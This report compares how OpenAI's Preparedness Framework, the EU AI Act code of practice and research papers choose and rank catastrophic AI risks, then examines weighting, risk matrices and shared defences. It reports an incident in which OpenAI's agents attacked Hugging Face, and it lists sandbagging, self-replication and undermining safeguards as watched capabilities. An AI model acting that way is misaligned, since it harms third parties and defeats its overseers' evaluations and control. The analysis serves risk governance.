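Safeguards cost money and slow companies down, so companies and regulators apply the strictest ones to only a few risks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the European Union have both published criteria for choosing those risks. A risk that meets the criteria triggers tests, safeguards or legal duties.

OpenAI's and the European Union's criteria apply to harms far smaller than extinction, so neither set ranks routes to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament, by comparison, meant about 800 million deaths. The criteria are still useful here because they show what happens when people have to act on a list of risks.

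### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI watches a capability most closely, as a "tracked category", if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the most advanced AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | Evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible account of the threat ends in severe harm |
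| Net new | With the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

A risk must pass every test, so a very high score for severity can't make up for the lack of a way to measure it. The last test excludes only harms that are both gradual and remediable, so a slow harm still passes if nobody can remedy it.

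In April 2025, three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research). OpenAI sets two levels of capability for each. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

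OpenAI puts capabilities that fail a test, but could still contribute to severe harm, into "research categories". There are five:

- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently on safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which means surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources
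- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI promises to study these threats and develop better tests for them. For some, it also adds safeguards when a model is dangerous in a tracked category.

### Nuclear weapons, self-improvement and persuasion

OpenAI researches nuclear weapons but doesn't track them, although they could do more harm than almost anything in the tracked categories. It doesn't say which criterion they fail, but its explanation suggests the problem is measurability. Much of the necessary expertise is secret, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. An ordinary evaluation therefore can't establish how much a model would help.

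OpenAI also mentions physical barriers and legal controls, which make the causal path less plausible. This fits the earlier point that knowledge is only part of the capability required. OpenAI does try to stop its models from helping with nuclear weapons, and it tests whether they refuse. But these tests don't measure what a model could contribute if someone got past its refusals.

The nuclear category covers AI that helps someone obtain a weapon. Ord, the forecasters and both RAND teams assessed a different danger, war between governments that already have weapons.

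The tests leave much to judgement, as OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement and persuasion shows. Both could contribute to severe harm indirectly. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster AI research might produce new capabilities more quickly than people could oversee them, which might end in a loss of control. However, it removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

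OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought the exclusion was a mistake because a company should evaluate dangers long before they become serious.

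Measurement is probably not the main obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's persuasive ability quite precisely, but their experiments could not connect it to thousands of deaths. Nobody has made that connection for self-improvement either. OpenAI seems to treat the two capabilities differently because of how many uncertain steps it will accept between each one and the harm.

### The version in force

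On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite is already in progress and that the existing document mostly dates back to 2023.

The April 2025 version nevertheless appears to have remained in force into November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applies it to a new model called Astra, and no replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that level for cybersecurity, apparently before the update was ready.

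OpenAI's 2025 rule requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when Astra looked likely to reach that level, OpenAI paused much of the work on it but let some training and evaluation continue under its strictest security controls. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether those controls count as the specified safeguards. Either way, the threshold changed what OpenAI did and set its research back considerably.

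The attack on Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's own agents is a less favourable example. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes cyberattacks without human direction, and this attack seems close to that. OpenAI was tracking cyber capability, but it had left long-range autonomy in a research category because its account of the threat was not yet mature. The attack fell far short of severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but it supports Mowshowitz's worry that a company may still be studying a danger when the first incident happens. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

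### The European Union's characteristics and list

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting say that the code is voluntary and that these duties concern only the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from developers.

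In a 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists six characteristics from the code that help to identify a systemic risk:

- it is specific to advanced capabilities
- it has a significant impact
- it develops at high velocity
- its effects compound or cascade
- people would find it difficult or impossible to reverse
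- its impact is asymmetric, meaning that a few actors or events can cause disproportionately large effects.

The first two reflect the Act's legal definition, so they work much like requirements. The other four can strengthen the case for including a risk. The European approach therefore partly resembles a weighted score, although it assigns no points. A slow risk could still qualify because it cascades and is hard to reverse.

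The code also names four risks that companies following it must assess in any case. They are broader than OpenAI's tracked categories:

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Specified |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Specified, together with biological and chemical |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Specified |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities under research | Specified |
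| Harmful manipulation | Handled outside the framework | Specified |

OpenAI has to deal with both lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California, and covers all four European risks. The framework also uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

In the same document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations beforehand. Most of its levels for loss of control are also exploratory, and it is still researching nuclear and radiological threats. The European list obliges OpenAI to act on these risks, but the company still lacks good tests for several of them.

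### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

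The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name this set's recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

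Such requests come before formal proceedings, and the AI Office can follow them with its own evaluation of a model. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The topics published so far concern how companies protect, test and monitor their models. They don't show whether the AI Office would challenge a company for leaving a risk off its list, which would be the real test of the six characteristics. But the requests put pressure on companies to produce evidence, which may matter more in the first year than the exact wording of the criteria.

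### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions, which mostly concern who or what causes the harm. The last column shows how the paper classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which it treats as one risk.

| Dimension | The question | Answer for these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Competent |
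| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause the harm? | Humans |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or do several through their interactions? | Single agent |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or does it involve feedback and interactions? | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order |

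An epidemic and a chemical attack get the same seven answers, although only the epidemic grows by itself. "Linear" makes sense for the path from misuse of a model to an attack, but not for the spread of an epidemic afterwards. "Internalised" is harder to defend, since most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the attack.

The dimensions are better suited to choosing safeguards. Developers can guard against deliberate misuse by checking who their customers are and looking for malicious activity, and against accidents by investigating failures and making someone accountable for them. Chin also maps the steps from a hazard to the harm, which helps identify where people could intervene.

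Developers usually assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. The paper adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. One test of one model is unlikely to be very informative about the added risks.

The six criteria from the start of this report make the differences between the three schemes easier to see.

| Criterion | OpenAI | EU code | Chin |
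|---|---|---|---|
| Required capability and resources | Net new, which considers actor and cost | Specific to advanced capabilities | Competency, in part |
| Self-replication and scalability | No separate test | Compounding or cascading | Linearity, in part |
| Speed | Instantaneous | High velocity | None |
| Detectability before effect | None | None | None |
| Dependence on human cooperation | Net new, in part | Asymmetric impact | Entity and polarity, in part |
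| Reversibility | Irremediable | Difficult or impossible to reverse | None |

None of the three has a separate criterion for whether people would notice a harm in time. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion is about whether evaluators can detect a dangerous capability in a model. For example, a model's hacking skill may be easy to measure even if an actual attack would be very hard to notice.

### When a grave risk has no test

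OpenAI has a good reason to want the risks it tracks to be measurable. Its safeguards depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and without a test for that, the company would have to apply the safeguards to every model or to none.

The trouble is that the absence of a test doesn't make a risk smaller. Suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous in each of two areas. Only the first area has a test, which detects four out of five dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous in the first area falls to

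(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

In the second area it is still 10 per cent. The untested danger is now more than four times as likely as the tested one, but a rule that requires risks to be measurable would track only the tested one. Mowshowitz similarly objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

Once a risk is on the list, OpenAI responds to uncertainty about a model's level with more caution. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty about how to measure a whole category of risk, however, can lead to less caution.

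A more consistent rule would require some default safeguards for a plausible and severe risk until someone develops a test for it. But critics can always describe another danger that nobody knows how to measure, and safeguards could burden models that turn out to be harmless. Requiring risks to be plausible and severe would limit this problem but not remove it. OpenAI already does something similar when it can't overcome sandbagging, since it can assume a conservative upper limit on the model's capabilities.

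Measurability is also a matter of degree, so a category can meet the "measurable" criterion while much of the uncertainty about the actual danger remains. OpenAI tracks biology, where tests are relatively advanced, but in Hong and colleagues' trial, models that had done very well on written questions gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory. OpenAI allows for laboratory studies and other expensive evidence as well as automated tests, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

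### When an old hazard is still large

A strict novelty test can exclude the hazards to which AI adds the most risk. For example, AI might raise the chance of an old hazard this century from 4 to 5 per cent and create an equally severe new one with a 0.5 per cent chance. AI would then add twice as much risk through the old hazard, but only the new one would clearly be net new.

OpenAI's definition avoids part of this problem. An old kind of attack counts if AI would let a new kind of actor carry it out or make it much cheaper, so OpenAI can track known biological threats when a model would help novices create them. But making an outcome more likely isn't enough. Governments could already fight a full-scale nuclear war with their own weapons in 2021, so such a war would not be net new even if AI made it more likely by spreading false information during a crisis. Willis and colleagues count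 this kind of amplification among AI's main dangers.

The restriction is reasonable for a company, because OpenAI controls what its models add to the world's dangers but not the size of nuclear arsenals. A government that copied the test would have a worse list, because it is also responsible for protecting people from old hazards.

The choice of baseline matters as much as novelty itself. Suppose that each new generation of models raises the chance of some attack by 20 per cent. Compared only with the previous generation, no model ever seems to add much. After ten generations, though, the chance is

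1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times

what it was at the start. OpenAI's fixed baseline of about 2021 would reveal the whole increase.

OpenAI is less strict about the baseline when it decides how much protection a model needs. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

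These conditions make a rapid race to the bottom less likely, but they don't solve the problem of shared responsibility. If ten companies each offer a similar dangerous capability, any one of them could withdraw its model and leave the risk almost unchanged. Each could correctly say that it added little to the risk, although the ten together created all of it. A regulator can avoid this by assessing the companies together and applying the same requirement to all of them.

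## The assessments side by side: how weights and scoring rules change the order

OpenAI and the European Union each list risks to watch but don't rank them by danger. Most of the other assessments don't publish a ranking either. Only Ord and the forecasters give figures that a reader can sort from highest to lowest. In the table, the 2022 tournament represents the forecasting surveys.

| Assessment | Endpoint | Deciding criteria | Combining rule | Published order |
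|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Extinction | Whether the hazard starts, becomes global and reaches everyone | Multiply three conditional probabilities | None |
| Ord | Permanent loss of humanity's potential within 100 years | Chance of the event, and whether the loss is permanent | Multiply probabilities for AI and nuclear war; judgement elsewhere | AI, engineered pandemics, then nuclear war level with climate change |
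| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Left to each forecaster | Median forecast | Nuclear weapons, AI, natural pathogens, engineered pathogens |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | Left to each forecaster | Median forecast | AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens |
| Willis and colleagues (RAND, 2024) | Global catastrophe, over 30 years | Kind of harm, reach, quality of evidence | No combined figure | None |
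| Vermeer and colleagues (RAND, 2025) | Too few survivors to continue the species | Four capabilities of an AI system | An attempt needs all four | None, only a conclusion on each hazard |
| The takeover argument | Loss of human control | Number, speed or intelligence of AI systems; whether people could regain control | Argument without scores | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Five tests | A risk must pass all five | Two tiers, tracked and research |
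| EU code | Systemic risk under the AI Act | Six characteristics | Two work like requirements, four strengthen the case | Four named risks, unranked |

None of these assessments gives its criteria numerical weights, but analysts may still rank hazards differently because they care about different criteria. A small example shows how much weights can matter.

### One set of scores, several orders

Three unnamed routes have scores from 0 to 1 for ease (how readily the hazard could begin) and reach (how close it would come to affecting everyone). Route A scores 0.9 for ease and 0.1 for reach, B scores 0.3 and 0.6, and C scores 0.5 and 0.3.

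| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 0.7 on ease, 0.3 on reach | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.44 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 on ease, 0.7 on reach | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.36 | B, C, A |
| Ease × reach | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 | B, C, A |
| Gate of 0.5 on reach | Out | In | Out | B only |

Let w be the weight on ease, so that reach has a weight of 1 − w. The totals are then

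A: 0.1 + 0.8w

B: 0.6 − 0.3w

C: 0.3 + 0.2w.

A leads when w is above about 0.45, and B leads when it is below. C is a compromise between the other two, and no choice of weights alone puts it first, but a mixed rule can. If a gate of 0.25 on reach removes A, and the analyst then gives ease a weight of 0.7, C beats B by 0.44 to 0.39. Any of the three routes can therefore come first with the same scores.

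### When adding scores makes sense

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public bodies, allows weighted sums only when the criteria are "mutually preference independent". To check this, an analyst asks whether they could score the options on each criterion without knowing their scores on the others. The manual gives trifle as a counterexample. People's enjoyment of a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts won't predict which trifle they prefer.

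Extinction also fails this test, because ease matters only if a hazard can reach everyone. With equal weights, A ranks first even though its reach is the lowest of the three, because 0.45 of its 0.50 points come from ease. General preparedness comes closer to passing, since an official might reasonably give a hazard's speed about the same importance whether or not its damage is reversible.

The manual's remedy for dependent criteria is often to set a minimum level. Analysts reject any option below it and can usually add up the scores of the rest. This is the mixed rule that put C first. *Surrogate Weight Research* similarly describes thresholds and vetoes as ways to model conditions an option must meet to be acceptable.

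According to the manual, the thresholds used for gates can be arbitrary, and methods without trade-offs often fail to separate the options. In the example, a gate on reach leaves two routes with a threshold of 0.25, one with 0.5 and none with 0.65. A gate is easiest to justify when its threshold comes from the endpoint itself, such as the smallest population that could continue the species.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the UK government's 2024 guidance, says that importance alone must not determine a criterion's weight. Someone buying a family car may care most about safety, but if all the cars on offer are equally safe, safety can't help them choose. The guidance therefore recommends "swing weights", which reflect how far apart the best and worst options are on a criterion and how much that difference matters. By the same reasoning, if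 every hazard on a list would do equally permanent harm, permanence should have little influence on their order, however important it is.

Even with equal weights, the order depends on how the analyst scales the scores. Suppose the analyst stretches each scale so that the lowest route scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1) and C becomes about (0.33, 0.40). Equal weights now give A and B 0.50 each and C 0.37, so A no longer leads B. The original scores ran from 0.3 to 0.9 for ease but only from 0.1 to 0.6 for reach, so ease had more influence on the order than its weight suggested.

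The British guidance tests its worked example by changing the weights. When the weight on the second of four criteria rises from 50 to 60 per cent and two other weights fall by five points each, Option C overtakes Option A by 83 to 82.5. The reversal also depends on C's score of 80 on the first criterion. An earlier table in the guidance gives that score as 40, which would leave A ahead by 82.5 to 75 under the new weights.

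### Why multiplying ratings fails

Many scoring systems use ordinal ratings, in which the numbers show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that these numbers are labels for categories and that addition and multiplication are undefined for them. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) illustrates this by replacing the numbers with letters, which gives products such as B × C that have no clear meaning.

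The three routes show what can go wrong. Suppose that an analyst only ranks them on each criterion, with 1 for the lowest and 3 for the highest. A is then (3, 1), B is (1, 3) and C is (2, 2). The products depend on which numbers stand for low, middle and high:

| Labels | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C first |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A three-way tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | C last |

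All three sets of labels contain the same information, so the differences in the results come entirely from the labels.

Engineers multiply ratings like these in failure mode and effects analysis, the method that Sienicki and Sienicki adapted without its scores. The usual "risk priority number" is severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection. Ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, and so do ratings of 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure might kill somebody and the second might be a nuisance. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns safety checks in radiotherapy, uses the method but acknowledges this problem and concludes that the number is not reliably suited to setting priorities.

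Multiplying scores is correct when they are conditional probabilities, as in the three-stage model. If B's 0.3 and 0.6 were such probabilities, their product, 0.18, would be the chance that B begins and reaches everyone. But if 0.3 is only a rating of how easy B looks, 0.18 doesn't measure anything.

Whether to add or multiply ratings can also depend on how the scale is spaced. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up means ten times as likely or ten times as severe, adding the ratings is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. Krisper describes a car-safety method that adds roughly logarithmic ratings, but objects that its categories are so ambiguous that the same situation can receive different ratings.

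### Counting one fact twice

An analyst can change a criterion's weight without noticing by splitting it in two. If the analyst divides ease into "needs few people" and "needs little money", gives each route its old ease score on both, and weights the resulting three criteria equally, A gets 0.63, C gets 0.43 and B gets 0.40. B falls from second place to last, although the evidence about it hasn't changed.

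*Multi-criteria analysis* suggests a test for whether two criteria, such as speed and detectability, overlap like this. Imagine two hazards that each leave ten weeks to respond. One spreads quickly but can be detected early, the other spreads slowly but stays hidden longer, and they are otherwise alike. If the analyst is equally worried about both hazards, speed and detectability matter only through the response window, and a single score for the window should replace them.

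Correlation alone doesn't justify merging two criteria. The manual's example is a drug company that cares about medical need and profit. Drugs for widespread, serious diseases tend to score well on both, but the company might still prefer the more needed of two equally profitable drugs. Similarly, an analyst might worry more about a fast hazard for a reason other than the response window, such as the panic it would cause.

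Counts of published claims can contain the same error. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes. To compare countries, they counted how often each one came up, including both explicit mentions and their own inferences. A country that several researchers have praised for the same advantage gains a point each time. Jehn and colleagues sensibly call the result illustrative rather than definitive, and say a more systematic comparison would need an index built from measured indicators.

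### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of frequency against severity in which each cell has a priority, often shown as red, amber or green. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge how severe an uncertain consequence is.

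Krisper retells an example from Cox in which machine X spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and machine Y spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but Y would get a higher severity rating and therefore a higher priority, although X spills about five times as much.

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more frequent ones tend to be less severe. Suppose a grid has two rows and two columns, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Hazard P has a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15, so its expected harm is 0.09. Hazard Q has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, so its expected harm is 0.14. The grid rates P "medium", because one of its numbers is high, and Q "low".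 If the two numbers for every hazard add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "medium" hazard has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, so ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate than using the grid.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that negative correlations are quite common. Catastrophic hazards often show them. For example, small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and small epidemics are more common than large pandemics. The three routes also show this pattern, because the easiest to start has the least reach.

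Cox recommended caution, but risk matrices remain popular. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends that AI developers use them, alongside other techniques, to compare risks and set priorities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) reports that they are increasingly used in public warnings and proposes a framework to make the results coherent. A matrix is quick to use, and it at least makes a team discuss likelihood and severity separately.

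Critics would replace matrices with numbers. Krisper favours ranges and probability distributions, and Rozell's *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (2015) recommends simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement. Numbers are better if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty, but they can't make up for missing evidence. When estimates differ as widely as those for nuclear war, a quantitative model will mostly show that the order is unknown, whereas a matrix would hide that uncertainty by putting nuclear war in one cell.

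### Four sources of disagreement

Two assessments can disagree because they use different endpoints, weights, or rules for combining criteria, or because they rest on different beliefs about the hazards. The table shows which of these four sources explains most of each main disagreement.

| Clash | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 team says nuclear war could end in extinction; its 2025 team expects survivors | Endpoint | The 2024 team surveyed possible consequences; the 2025 team asked whether AI could use a war to kill everyone |
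| Superforecasters rank nuclear weapons above AI for mass death, but below it for extinction | Endpoint | The same people answered about two death tolls |
| RAND finds direct extinction very hard; its critics expect takeover first | Endpoint, then facts | They also disagree about whether control would last |
| Ord ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war; superforecasters do the opposite | Facts | Their different endpoints explain little of the gap |
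| Experts consider an AI catastrophe six times as likely as superforecasters do | Facts | The endpoint and period are the same |
| The EU code names manipulation as a risk; OpenAI leaves it outside its framework | Combining rule | OpenAI excludes a risk that fails any one test |
| Beard and colleagues want numbers for setting priorities; RAND's 2024 team doesn't rank by them | Combining rule | The RAND team thinks a single scale hides too much |
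| Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development; others would accept it | Weights and facts | They differ over the value of AI's benefits and the chance of disaster |

Weights can explain a clash only if the two sides roughly agree on the scores and a change of weights would turn one side's order into the other's. Only the dispute about a shutdown comes close, and it concerns what to do about AI, not where AI ranks among hazards. Ord and the superforecasters give probabilities, which have no separate weights for speed or ease. Vermeer's team uses gates, so its conclusions don't depend on weights either. In these cases, then, weighting doesn't explain most of the disagreements, and differences in endpoints and beliefs about facts explain more.

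The answer depends somewhat on what counts as a weight. Someone who looks only at extinction could be said to give every smaller catastrophe a weight of zero, and the three endpoint clashes would then be about weights too. But unlike real conflicts of value, they are easy to resolve, because an analyst can publish separate figures for mass death and extinction, as the tournament did, and readers with different priorities can use both.

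Forecasters may also weight hazards without realising it. Someone who especially fears fast hazards might give them higher probabilities, and nobody can rule this out while forecasters publish only their final figures. But giving a piece of evidence more weight expresses a belief about what it implies. Later events can confirm or refute that belief, but not a judgement that speed matters more than reach. The list of clashes is also a selection, so the number of rows for each source doesn't measure its share of all clashes.

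Weights matter more once a government has estimates and must decide what to fund. Two officials who agreed on every probability could still choose different projects if only one of them counted future people equally with people alive today.

### What a comparable assessment would publish

Readers could find the source of a disagreement much faster if every assessment published the following:

- **Endpoint.** The tournament's definitions are good models, because they specify both a death toll and the period in which the deaths occur.
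- **Time span.** Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers a century. If the risk were spread evenly, the figure for the 30 years in RAND's 2024 assessment would be 1 − 0.9^0.3, or about 3 per cent.
- **Actor.** The assessment should state whether a government, a small group, an AI system, an accident or nature starts the hazard, and where it counts a pandemic that AI helped to cause.
- **Assumed response.** Beard and colleagues generally assume that people go on reducing risks about as much as they do now, whereas Ord assumes that they will do substantially more.
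- **Scores with ranges.** Each score needs a definition, a lower and an upper value, and a note on the evidence behind it.
- **Combining rule.** This includes any weights, the position of any gates, and the reasons for both.
- **Sensitivity test.** The assessment should report which changes to the scores, weights or gates would alter the order.

The three routes show why a ranking needs both the ranges and the sensitivity test. If every score could be 0.1 too high or too low, then with equal weights A's total could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, B's from 0.35 to 0.55 and C's from 0.30 to 0.50, so no order is secure. The gate of 0.5 on reach gives a more secure result, because B's reach is at least 0.5 and neither A's nor C's could be more than 0.4. Errors of this size would not change that result, but a lower gate could. In summary, A leads if ease has more than about 45 per cent of the weight,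 its lead at equal weights is within the margin of error, and only B passes a gate of 0.5.

Full publication would be unwise for some hazards, as Ord and the tournament's organisers recognised for engineered pathogens. Assessors could still publish their endpoint, period and rule, give broad ranges for such hazards, and let independent reviewers check the rest in confidence. *Multi-criteria analysis* draws a similar lesson from an American dispute over nuclear waste sites, after which analysts recommended stating value judgements explicitly and having outside experts review the work.

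### From criteria to shared defences

The criteria can guide spending even when the order of hazards is uncertain, because each one corresponds to a way of making a catastrophe less likely or reducing the number of people it kills.

| Criterion | Defence | Hazards it could help against |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and detectability | A shorter delay between warning and decision | Pandemics, asteroid impacts, AI incidents |
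| Dependence on human cooperation | Protection for people who refuse to help or report a danger | Deliberate harm by groups or AI systems |
| Scalability and reach | Food supplies that can survive failed harvests | Nuclear war, very large eruptions, large asteroid impacts |
| Reversibility | Local repair skills and less dependence on single suppliers | Solar storms, cyberattacks, severe pandemics, over-reliance on AI |
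| Required capability | Limits on the specific equipment or systems involved | Usually one hazard at a time |

Jehn and colleagues provide evidence for the rows on food and reversibility. They group nuclear war, eruptions and asteroid impacts because all three can darken the sky and reduce harvests. They also group solar storms, cyberattacks and extremely deadly pandemics because each could disrupt electricity and industry across continents. The most common factors across all the hazards they studied were geographical isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government and decentralisation.

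These defences can conflict. Isolation helps keep a disease out, but an isolated country may struggle to import spare parts afterwards. Jehn and colleagues found no place resilient to every hazard. Australia was resilient in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation.

The value of a shared defence doesn't depend on getting the ranking right. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of extinction this century at 0.5 per cent for one hypothetical hazard, 0.3 per cent for another and 0.2 per cent for a third. Halving the top risk would remove 0.25 percentage points, while a shared defence that cut all three risks by 30 per cent would remove 0.30. If the analyst had the top and bottom hazards the wrong way round, halving the supposed top risk would remove only 0.10 points, but the shared defence would still remove 0.30.

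Choosing defences one at a time from the top of a list can also go wrong. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that this method fails to remove the most risk when the benefits of different projects are uncertain but correlated. Imagine a government that can afford two of three projects to secure food after a catastrophe. The best has a 60 per cent chance of working. The next has a 55 per cent chance, but relies on the same untested assumption and works only if the best one does. The weakest has a 40 per cent chance and is independent of both. The two highest-ranked projects together have a 60 per cent chance that at least one works. Pairing the best with the weakest raises this to

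1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76 per cent.

Cox therefore recommends choosing a portfolio of projects instead of working down a list. For extinction, the portfolio should include defences against smaller catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, argues that a civilisation that avoids smaller catastrophes or handles them well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces a threat that could kill everyone.
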